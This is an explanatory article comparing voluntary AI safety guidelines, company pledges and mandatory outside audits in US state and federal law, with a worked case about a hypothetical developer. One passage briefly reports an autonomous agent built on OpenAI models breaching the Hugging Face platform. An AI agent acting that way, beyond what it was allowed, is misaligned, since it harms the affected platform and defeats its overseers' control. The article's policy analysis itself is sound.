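# Voluntary guidelines and mandatory independent evaluation in AI legislation

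## What a law can require, and who does the checking

Governments that want companies to build artificial intelligence (AI) safely have to decide whether to require anything of them and who judges whether they have done enough. Some governments publish advice that companies are free to ignore. Others require companies to test their most powerful models and publish the results, or to let in an outside auditor. Several proposals in the US Congress would go further and allow the government to hold back a model it considers too dangerous.

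The United States went from voluntary pledges to a state law requiring audits in about three years. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety pledges at the White House. By January 2024 the Commerce Department was requiring some developers to hand over safety test results before release, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). That requirement came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked a year later. At the state level, California's legislature passed a strict bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish their safety rules and report on their models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first American law to require a yearly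 outside audit of such developers, starting in January 2028. California and New York, the other two states with laws of this kind, have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Models, evaluations and safety frameworks

These laws apply to frontier models, which Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe as the most advanced foundation models, meaning general-purpose models trained on large bodies of data. Because "most advanced" is too vague for a statute, legislators count computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill of July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures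 Act* and the California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) use the same figure.

A company can usually work out before training whether a model will cross a threshold based on computing operations. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and as training methods improve, a smaller run may produce an equally dangerous model. California's legislators conceded in the preamble to their law that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Oddly, the FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Department to raise the threshold but never to lower it. Under President Trump's June 2026 executive order on government testing, the National Security Agency instead sets a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches it counts as a "covered frontier model" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive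 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The benchmark is a more direct measure of the capabilities people worry about, but the public cannot see where the threshold is set.

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. To test hacking ability, for example, testers may give a model a copy of a real program, ask it to find a way in, and check whether the attack works. Tom's Hardware reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic then limited the model's release because of this ability, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The company both measured the ability and made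 the separate decision about release.

A finding of thousands of unknown flaws is hard to misinterpret, but other results are less clear because testers often cannot be sure that an evaluation measures what they want it to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats this problem as unsolved. Experts also disagree about which risks matter most and how they would arise.

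A safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes) is a company's written set of rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. Staff use it to decide what to do with a test result. A typical rule has the form "if the model can do X, we add safeguard Y before release". Under the California and Illinois laws, the company picks its own thresholds and safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, and the California and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, and the lists differ on hacking. The FRONTIER Act covers a model that helps someone develop a cyber weapon with assistance they could not get publicly. California and Illinois cover expert-level help with chemical,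 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, a model that helps a human hacker can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the federal bill but fall outside both state laws.

### Voluntary or mandatory, company or outsider

Voluntary and mandatory schemes both exist in two forms, one in which companies check themselves and one in which somebody independent does. The companies that made the voluntary pledges of 2023 mostly judged their own performance. California made reporting compulsory but left the judging to the company. Illinois made both reporting and an outside check compulsory.

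The remaining combination, a voluntary promise with an outside check, is the newest. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord on frontier models. It calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's internal safety controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement and gives no regulator a way to punish a company that drops out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of that month.

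A government can also be the outside evaluator in a voluntary scheme. The June executive order asks developers to submit their strongest models for federal testing up to 30 days before release, and Prairie Public notes that the order expressly bars interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

The usual argument for third parties, which the Center for Democracy and Technology makes, is that they have fewer conflicts of interest than the developer's own staff and bring other expertise. How far this holds depends on who chooses the third party, who pays it and what it may see. Under the audit clause of the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but may require it to read the records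 on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The bill is stricter about the private bodies that would judge whether safeguards are good enough. They would need a government licence, which would require them to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry.

### Six arrangements

The table sorts the options by how much they take out of the company's hands.

| Arrangement | What is binding | Who judges | What follows from a bad result |
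|---|---|---|---|
| Public guideline | Nothing. A public body recommends good practice. | The company, if it follows the guideline at all | Whatever the company decides |
| Company pledge | Nothing in law. The company has given its word. | The company, or an outsider it agrees to admit | Whatever the company decides, plus public criticism if it breaks its word |
| Compelled disclosure | Publishing a safety framework, following it, and reporting evaluations truthfully | The company judges the model; the state can check that the reports exist and are true | The company must report the result but may still release. The state can seek fines for missing or false reports. |
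| Compliance audit | Hiring an outside auditor at set intervals and giving it access | The auditor, who compares the company's conduct with the law or with its own framework | A report to the authorities and, with redactions, to the public. The state can seek fines for the breach. The release can go ahead. |
| Adequacy assessment | Hiring a qualified outside assessor, giving it access and answering its findings | The assessor, who asks whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Recommended corrections and a report to the government. Whether anyone can stop the release depends on a separate power. |
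| Government test or ban | Passing the test, or keeping off the market what the law forbids | A public agency; for a ban, the legislature has judged in advance | The agency can delay, restrict or block the release. Under a ban, a good test result does not help. |

Real laws combine several of these. The FRONTIER Act, for example, provides for compelled disclosure, a compliance audit, an adequacy assessment and an emergency power to suspend a model.

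People confuse compliance audits and adequacy assessments more than any other pair, because outsiders carry out both. If a framework's only rule on hacking is that two engineers must read the test results before release, a compliance auditor who finds two signatures on the file reports that the company complied. An adequacy assessor asks whether two engineers and one test are enough for a model that powerful, and may well conclude that they are not. The Illinois audit is a compliance audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes it as confirming that companies keep to their own standards, so a company with a weak framework can pass it.

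### Evaluating a model and stopping its release

A law can require a company to evaluate its model without requiring it to let anyone else do so. It can also require an outside evaluation without giving anyone the power to act on a bad result. And a government can have the power to stop a release even if nobody is required to test the model first. Supporters of "mandatory testing" do not always make clear which of these they want.

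The July text of the FRONTIER Act puts outside evaluation and the power to stop a model in separate sections. If the licensed assessor finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer must reply to the assessor in writing within 14 days and report to the Commerce Department within 30. The bill fines developers for failures such as not hiring an assessor, refusing it access or leaving its report unanswered, but not for a poor assessment. The assessor must refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce only if it concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral.

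That leaves a wide gap between "not good enough" and "imminent catastrophe". Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted the idea of licensed assessors, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give the government ways to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier. The gap is probably partly deliberate, since a power to stop any model with an imperfect report would amount to licensing.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals that divide the work differently. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would have private bodies carry out the evaluations and would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Congress had passed neither by early December 2026.

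In June 2026 the government used its power to stop AI models without requiring tests. The Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12 and lifted them on June 30, according to Harris and Cho. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models and that Anthropic complied by taking both offline. The same month, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. The government's testing scheme was voluntary on paper throughout, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system that grew out of it "de facto" licensing. The order does not require companies to take part, but a company that expects export controls if it refuses may not feel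 it has much choice.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has just trained a frontier model and plans to release it in three weeks. Larkfield had revenue of $4 billion last year and $6 billion over the past 36 months, during which it spent $12 billion on AI. One of its own evaluations, which measures how much the model helps a person carry out cyberattacks, gave a borderline result. Depending on how the data is read, the model may or may not have crossed the threshold at which Larkfield's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release.

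Larkfield is big enough for the heavier duties in California, Illinois and the federal bill, but the thresholds differ. Both states set theirs at $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. The July text of the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses a 36-month period and has two tiers. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, needs a compliance audit. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, needs a licensed assessor as well. Larkfield's revenue last year was $4 billion, so it reaches the upper tier only because the bill adds up three years of revenue. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, has since revised it, so these figures could change.

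The kind of risk matters as well as the size of the company. The federal bill lists helping a human hacker as a catastrophic risk if the possible harm is large enough. The two state lists probably leave it out. However, both states require a large developer to comply with its own framework, so Larkfield's own hacking rule may still bind it, though the statutes do not settle this.

Larkfield's release is three weeks away, so a full 30-day federal review would delay it by more than a week. A yearly auditor might not arrive for months, and would then check whether Larkfield had followed its framework, even though the dispute is over what the test result meant. Someone has to interpret the borderline result before the release, and unless the law assigns that job to an outsider, it falls to Larkfield, which also has the most to lose from a delay.

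## Guidelines that a public body writes and companies may follow

In the United States, Congress can pass an act instructing an agency to write voluntary guidelines, usually by a deadline. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from companies, academics and advocacy groups, and issues a final version. The act binds only the agency, so companies can adopt the guidelines, borrow parts of them or ignore them. The agency is usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards and has no power to police how AI companies use them.

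### The VET AI Act

U.S. Senators John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced a bill of this kind, the *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on July 31, 2025. VET stands for "Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy". The bill would give NIST one year from enactment to write guidelines for "assurance", which means checking a developer's claims about an AI system, or looking for serious faults in the system and in how the company tests and manages it. NIST would have to review the guidelines at least every two years. They would cover AI systems in general, including programs that sort job applications as well as frontier models.

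The bill's guidance would be voluntary, and no company would have to hire a third-party evaluator. Part of the guidance would be for companies that evaluate themselves, using staff whose reporting lines protect them from conflicts of interest. The rest would be for third-party evaluators, who must share no owner or employees with the company, have relevant expertise, and be able to demonstrate financial independence. The bill does not settle whether an evaluator paid by a company can be financially independent of it.

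NIST would have to identify existing standards on privacy, harm to individuals, dataset quality, documentation and company governance. It would also recommend how often to assess a system, how broad the assessment should be, and the minimum information and technical resources the company should give the evaluator. This last recommendation is probably the most useful part of the bill, because an evaluator with little access will find few problems. The bill does not mention hacking, weapons or catastrophic risk, but NIST could cover them because its guidance must take account of a system's risks.

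NIST would have to release at least one draft of the guidelines for at least 30 days of public comment before finalizing them. Within 90 days of final publication, the Secretary of Commerce would set up an advisory committee of up to 20 people, including developers, assessors, unions and civil rights groups. The committee would have a year to recommend what qualifications, licences and independence an assessor should have. There would also be a separate study of whether enough competent assessors exist. If every step took the maximum time, the committee would deliver its recommendations about two years and three months after enactment.

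A company that ignored the guidelines would face no penalty and would not have to explain why. The Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito presents this as a merit, because the guidelines can only help the systems that adopt them. They would not affect a developer that declines to follow them, and a careless developer is presumably more likely to decline than a careful one.

Even this mild bill has struggled. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, according to MeriTalk. The current bill gained two more cosponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*. But LegiScan's *US SB2615*, a record of the bill's progress, lists nothing after its referral to committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have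 to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will hold both chambers in that Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The NIST framework and other variants

An act of January 2021 directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who in the organisation is responsible for what, "map" means working out where a system will be used and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing for those harms, and "manage" means deciding which risks to treat first and how. A companion document of July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI. Neither document has a pass mark, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. One of the stated purposes of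 the VET AI Act is to further the framework's goals.

Other bills in Congress would lead to more voluntary standards. The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office inside NIST, to develop guidance and performance benchmarks, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. The bill would also set up testbeds that draw on the Energy Department's national laboratories.

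Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) on April 27, 2026. The bill combines more than 20 earlier proposals under six titles, including support for AI whistleblowers. By late November, it had not reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

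Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires slightly more of companies. It instructs the government to draw up guidelines consistent with international norms, and it gives businesses a general duty to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can advise the businesses involved. The act sets no fines for ignoring this advice, so a company's main reason to follow it is to stay on good terms with the government.

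### CAISI's testing agreements

A public body can also do the testing itself and let companies refuse. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so testers can measure what the model can do rather than how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI gives the company feedback, and the company decides how to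 respond. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, so the administration could reshape it without asking Congress. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. But the Commerce Department said Burns was still being onboarded when it decided against the appointment, as relayed by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The department chose Chris Fall instead.

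In May, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website within a week of making it. Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The testing seems to have continued. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the president's new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

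During the pause, on July 23, CAISI and its British counterpart still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a complete working attack. The assessment also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting such attacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, pointed this out in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, but complained that CAISI had left out results on propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI plan had told CAISI to study Chinese models for both and to publish the results "as appropriate", and CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing them.

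By then Fall had resigned too, after about three months. In early November CAISI still had no permanent head and was not publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

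### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute has done better than CAISI even though it also has no direct regulatory powers, so a lack of legal power does not by itself explain CAISI's troubles. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts its budget at eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI, including part of a loan, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress appropriated. Both put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

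The published documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison is crude, because CAISI may have reported vulnerabilities that were classified or that the companies chose not to publish. There is clearer evidence that the UK institute has more standing in its government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department's export controls took the model offline in June, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

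The comparison covers only two offices in different systems of government, but it suggests that a voluntary testing office can be useful if it has enough money and ministers listen to it. Congress can supply the money fairly easily. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, a ceiling set by House appropriators, and a more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million. With either amount, companies still would not have to hand over models unless one of the proposals for compulsory federal testing became law.

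### Are guidelines faster, wiser and more candid?

An agency can revise a guideline without a vote in Congress, so guidelines ought to keep up with the technology better than statutes do. Events in 2026 partly support this. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, which was still in committee in late November. On October 16 NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort of its kind for AI agents. The advice includes giving agents as little access as possible, building ways to terminate them quickly, and using independent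 external auditors.

The NIST framework took two years to develop. The VET AI Act would allow one year for a first version and up to two between reviews, which is a long time in a field where companies release new frontier models every few months. If an agency can revise guidelines quickly, a new administration can also rewrite them quickly. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST framework.

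Another argument is that governments should experiment before they fix a standard in law, because nobody yet knows how to evaluate frontier models well. That premise is right, and a good standard would draw on experience like CAISI's 40-odd evaluations. But others can learn from that experience only if it is shared. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd, argues that open findings help later researchers and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. NIST's own advisory consortium, which grew to about 280 members, has not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

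The voluntary testing scheme that followed the June executive order is even less open. The White House finished the scheme's framework in August but had not released it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies left out of the official briefing might have to decide whether to join without reading the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The VET AI Act would prevent such secrecy around its own guidelines by requiring NIST to post every complete draft online.

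The candour argument is the strongest. Companies tell a friendly tester things they would keep from a regulator who might punish them, and developers did give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, though no law required it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts that this kind of access amounts to oversight. CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and Hatheway argues that a review with no consequences leaves the decision with a few executives. Both points can be true, since the lack of consequences makes companies more open but also makes the findings easy to ignore.

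The June export controls may have weakened the bargain, because CAISI is part of the department that imposed them. There is no sign that CAISI's test results caused the decision, but a cautious company might now wonder who else will see the results of its own tests.

### How a guideline hardens

A guideline that is voluntary when published can gain force later, often without any change to its text. For example, the government can use procurement to enforce it by refusing to buy AI systems that haven't been evaluated against it. NIST mentions a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration, the federal government's central purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation. The memorandum connects CAISI's testers with government buyers, but it doesn't make evaluation a condition of sale.

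Voluntary guidelines can also matter in lawsuits. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published guideline is useful evidence of what that care involves. An injured person can cite the steps the company skipped, and a company that took those steps can cite them in its defence. Some states have written a version of this into statute. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI document or a comparable framework. The conditions of this defence therefore change when NIST revises the document.

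Later laws can also cite a guideline. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe the company's approach to incorporating national and international standards. The developer must follow its own framework, so California can enforce a NIST practice that the developer copies into it. Similarly, companies may sign the European Union's code of practice to show that they meet binding duties. Under the VET AI Act, the advisory committee's recommendations on assessors' qualifications and licensing could later serve as a first draft of a licensing law.

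Once a voluntary guideline hardens enough to determine who wins a contract or a lawsuit, companies have strong reason to fight over its wording and to be careful about what they tell the people drafting it. Drafting would then be somewhat slower, and companies somewhat less candid.

### Larkfield under a guideline

Suppose Congress has passed the VET AI Act, NIST has published its guidelines, and Larkfield has three weeks and a borderline hacking result. The guidelines would help Larkfield brief an outside evaluator and would suggest what records and access to provide. The bill does not require NIST to specify how much help to a hacker is too much, so Larkfield might still have to work out what its score means. It would also have to find a qualified evaluator quickly, in a market whose capacity the bill orders the Commerce Department to study.

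The October practices wouldn't settle the matter either, because they cover agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, while Larkfield's worry is a model that follows a human attacker's instructions.

CAISI could be more useful. If Larkfield already had an agreement with it, CAISI's staff could run their own hacking tests on a version of the model without safeguards and compare the results with dozens of earlier evaluations. This would give Larkfield a second opinion from people with no stake in the launch date, but Larkfield might hesitate to ask for it after watching what happened to Anthropic in June. If it did ask, and CAISI concluded that the model had crossed the threshold, Larkfield could still release the model on schedule, and the public might never hear of the disagreement. The finding would probably matter only later, if a criminal used the model to shut down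 a hospital and the hospital's lawyers found CAISI's warning in Larkfield's files.

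## Company pledges and how far they have been kept

Unlike a guideline that NIST writes for a whole industry, a pledge commits a named company, and anyone who catches the company breaking it can say so. Leading AI companies have made three main rounds of safety pledges since 2023, and researchers have tried to assess how well they kept the earlier ones.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to eight commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the commitments' wording.

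The main promise on testing was to "red-team" new models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a model to see what it will do. Companies were to use both their own staff and independent experts, and to test for risks from weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. Other commitments covered paying outsiders who report flaws and guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

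The July text applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company could release a model as strong as GPT-4 without testing it and still keep its word. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but nobody has the job of deciding when that happens. A company could argue that California's law ended its promises in January 2026, although that law leaves out much of what they covered, such as work on bias.

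### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the number later grew to twenty. Many of today's safety frameworks originated in these commitments. Each company promised to assess its models before deployment, set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and publish a framework explaining both. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

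That last promise is much stronger than anything in the 2023 text, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The promises about outsiders are weaker. The AI Seoul Summit (2024) text calls for approaches that are "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Companies also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing their models, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

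Publishing a framework is one of the easiest promises to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one by November 2025.

### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. The signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

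The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits", which the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes almost in full:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, both for what they can do and for whether they behave as intended. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models should not hack into systems in unintended ways.
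2. An internal team with the authority to do so checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they found.

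This gives outsiders a more regular role than either earlier round did. But the auditor checks whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so the review is closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment.

The company also chooses the auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists what the text leaves open, including the auditor's qualifications, the test of independence, the audit methods, and whether anyone outside the company will see the report. The board committee has no instructions on what to do if the auditor finds something serious. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump planned to name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort.

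Accepting outside auditors was a change for the Trump administration. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down.

In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

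### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues produced the most careful study of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as "does the company do external red-teaming?", and answered each for all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers independently and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the promises were vague. It is hard to say, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

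The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places.

The results on testing were worse than the average suggests. Seven of the 16 companies showed evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the risks named in the pledge. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the office now called CAISI. Five companies had published safety evaluations.

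Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and the figures differ only because Palantir gets no marks in the first and full marks in the second. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. Companies averaged 34% on paying outsiders to report flaws.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the high marks are too generous. Watermarking (marking AI-made images and audio so that people can recognise them) averaged 92%, partly because companies that make neither got full marks. Every company got a point for joining a forum because all of them belonged to the same NIST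 consortium. So 53% is a rough measure of what companies could show, and it may overstate or understate what they did.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

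The study set a deliberately demanding standard and acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so much of the gap is not due to missing science. The study rates companies' written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Its most useful finding is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for anyone to tell afterwards whether the company kept its word.

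The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses conduct more broadly. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

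Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users add their own safeguards. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The weakened pause pledges are better evidence than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

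Some signatories of the Joint Commitment probably did promise something new, although the newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers in place. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read scored zero on internal audit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to find a way of auditing its framework. If those two companies do hire outside auditors, the commitment will have changed their practice.

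### A comparison group from the chemical industry

None of these studies can show whether a pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without promising anything. Finding out would require comparing companies that made a pledge with similar companies that did not, using a measure of performance that the companies do not choose themselves.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examines self-regulation in the American chemical industry. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry was under great pressure to show it could behave responsibly. Its main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that every member had to adopt. When King and Lenox studied it, the association did not send in independent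 inspectors and had no explicit penalties for members who ignored the code.

US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions to the government. King and Lenox took about a decade of these reports, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They then compared companies that had joined Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not.

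The companies that joined already tended to pollute more than their peers. After the programme started, they also improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a poor performer can join the programme, share in its good reputation and change little.

Companies chose whether to join, so King and Lenox cannot fully rule out that members differed from non-members in some other way. AI also differs from the chemical industry in that a handful of famous companies build frontier models, and journalists watch them more closely than anyone watches a mid-sized chemical plant. But companies in both industries have an incentive to join and do little. King and Lenox could check the voluntary programme only because the law required companies to report their emissions, and there are no equivalent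 reports for AI.

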